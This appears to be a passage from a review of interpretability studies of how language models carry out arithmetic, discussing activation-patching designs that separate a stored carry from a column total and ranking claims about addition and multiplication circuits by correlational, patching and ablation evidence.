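Baeumel and colleagues designed their digit swaps in Llama 3 8B so that the possible explanations would predict different answers. For 347+231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from a sum whose units add up to 12. The answer should be 572 if these neurons hold only the last digit, and 582 if they also pass on the carry. They conclude from such swaps in the units and the tens that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

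The carry swaps in the six-layer multiplier can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored column total, because the paired problems nearly always had the same column sum. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs whose column sums differ modulo 10 would distinguish the two.

Suppose the original problem has a column sum of 40 and a carry of 10, which make 50, so its answer digit is 0. The researchers replace the vector that predicts this digit with one from a problem whose carry is 5:

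| Column sum in the other problem | Digit if the vector holds only the carry | Digit if it holds the column total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40+5 = 45, so 5 | 45, so 5 |
| 43 | 40+5 = 45, so 5 | 48, so 8 |
| 50 | 40+5 = 45, so 5 | 55, so 5 |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two explanations. A column sum of 50 doesn't distinguish them, because it differs from 40 by a multiple of ten and so gives the same digit.

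Even an answer of 8 would leave some doubt about whether the vector stores the total, because the vector might hold the carry and the column sum separately. The patch would then copy both, and a later layer would add them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to replace only the part of the vector that seems to hold the carry. If the answer then became 5, the two quantities would be separable.

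Their test with averaged vectors can't show whether the vector holds the column total or only the carry. When they copied in the average vector of all problems with a certain carry, without matching the column sums, the patch worked only about 10% of the time, compared with 85 to 95% for matched pairs. This seems to favour the column total, because the average should have worked well if the vector held only the carry. But they patched every layer, including the last, where the vector determines the digit by itself. An average copied there produces the same digit for every problem, and that digit is right about one time in ten, regardless of what earlier layers hold.

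### Three kinds of support

The main claims about addition and multiplication rest on correlations, on changes that are enough to alter the answer, and on damage from removal. The table ranks them by how much evidence of these kinds they have, with the best supported first:

| Claim | Correlation | Is changing the site enough? | Does removal do damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B forms a sum at the last token | probes find the sum's angles | copying works between sums and months in over 60% of cases | without 28 neurons, accuracy falls from 95% to 24% |
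| Llama 3 8B brings numbers to the last token in two middle layers | some heads each attend to one number | these layers are enough for 99.5% of the three-number sums it solves | yes, in most tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku handles size and last digit separately | features follow one or the other | replacing a lookup feature changes a predicted year as expected | suppressing one pathway leaves the other mostly intact |
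| Small addition networks use carries | some head outputs form clusters | only the digit that depends on the carry changes | tested for whole heads |
| GPT-J stores numbers on a helix | the formula fits its activations | fitted vectors work almost as well as real ones | related test in GPT-2-XL only |
| A six-layer multiplier uses the carry or column total | activations form a ring | yes, in up to 84% of cases for one column | not tested |
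| General language models use carries | probes read the carry | for the first digit in Gemma-2-9B | not shown |
| A two-layer multiplier stores digit products at earlier tokens | attention patterns and a column-total probe | not tested | not tested |

The claim that general language models form digit products when they multiply has none of these kinds of support.

The order is a judgement, because the tests differ in quality. A removal test is stronger evidence when removing something else does little harm, as with the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, because part of the information may sit at a position the patch doesn't change, as seems to happen with column 4 in the six-layer multiplier.
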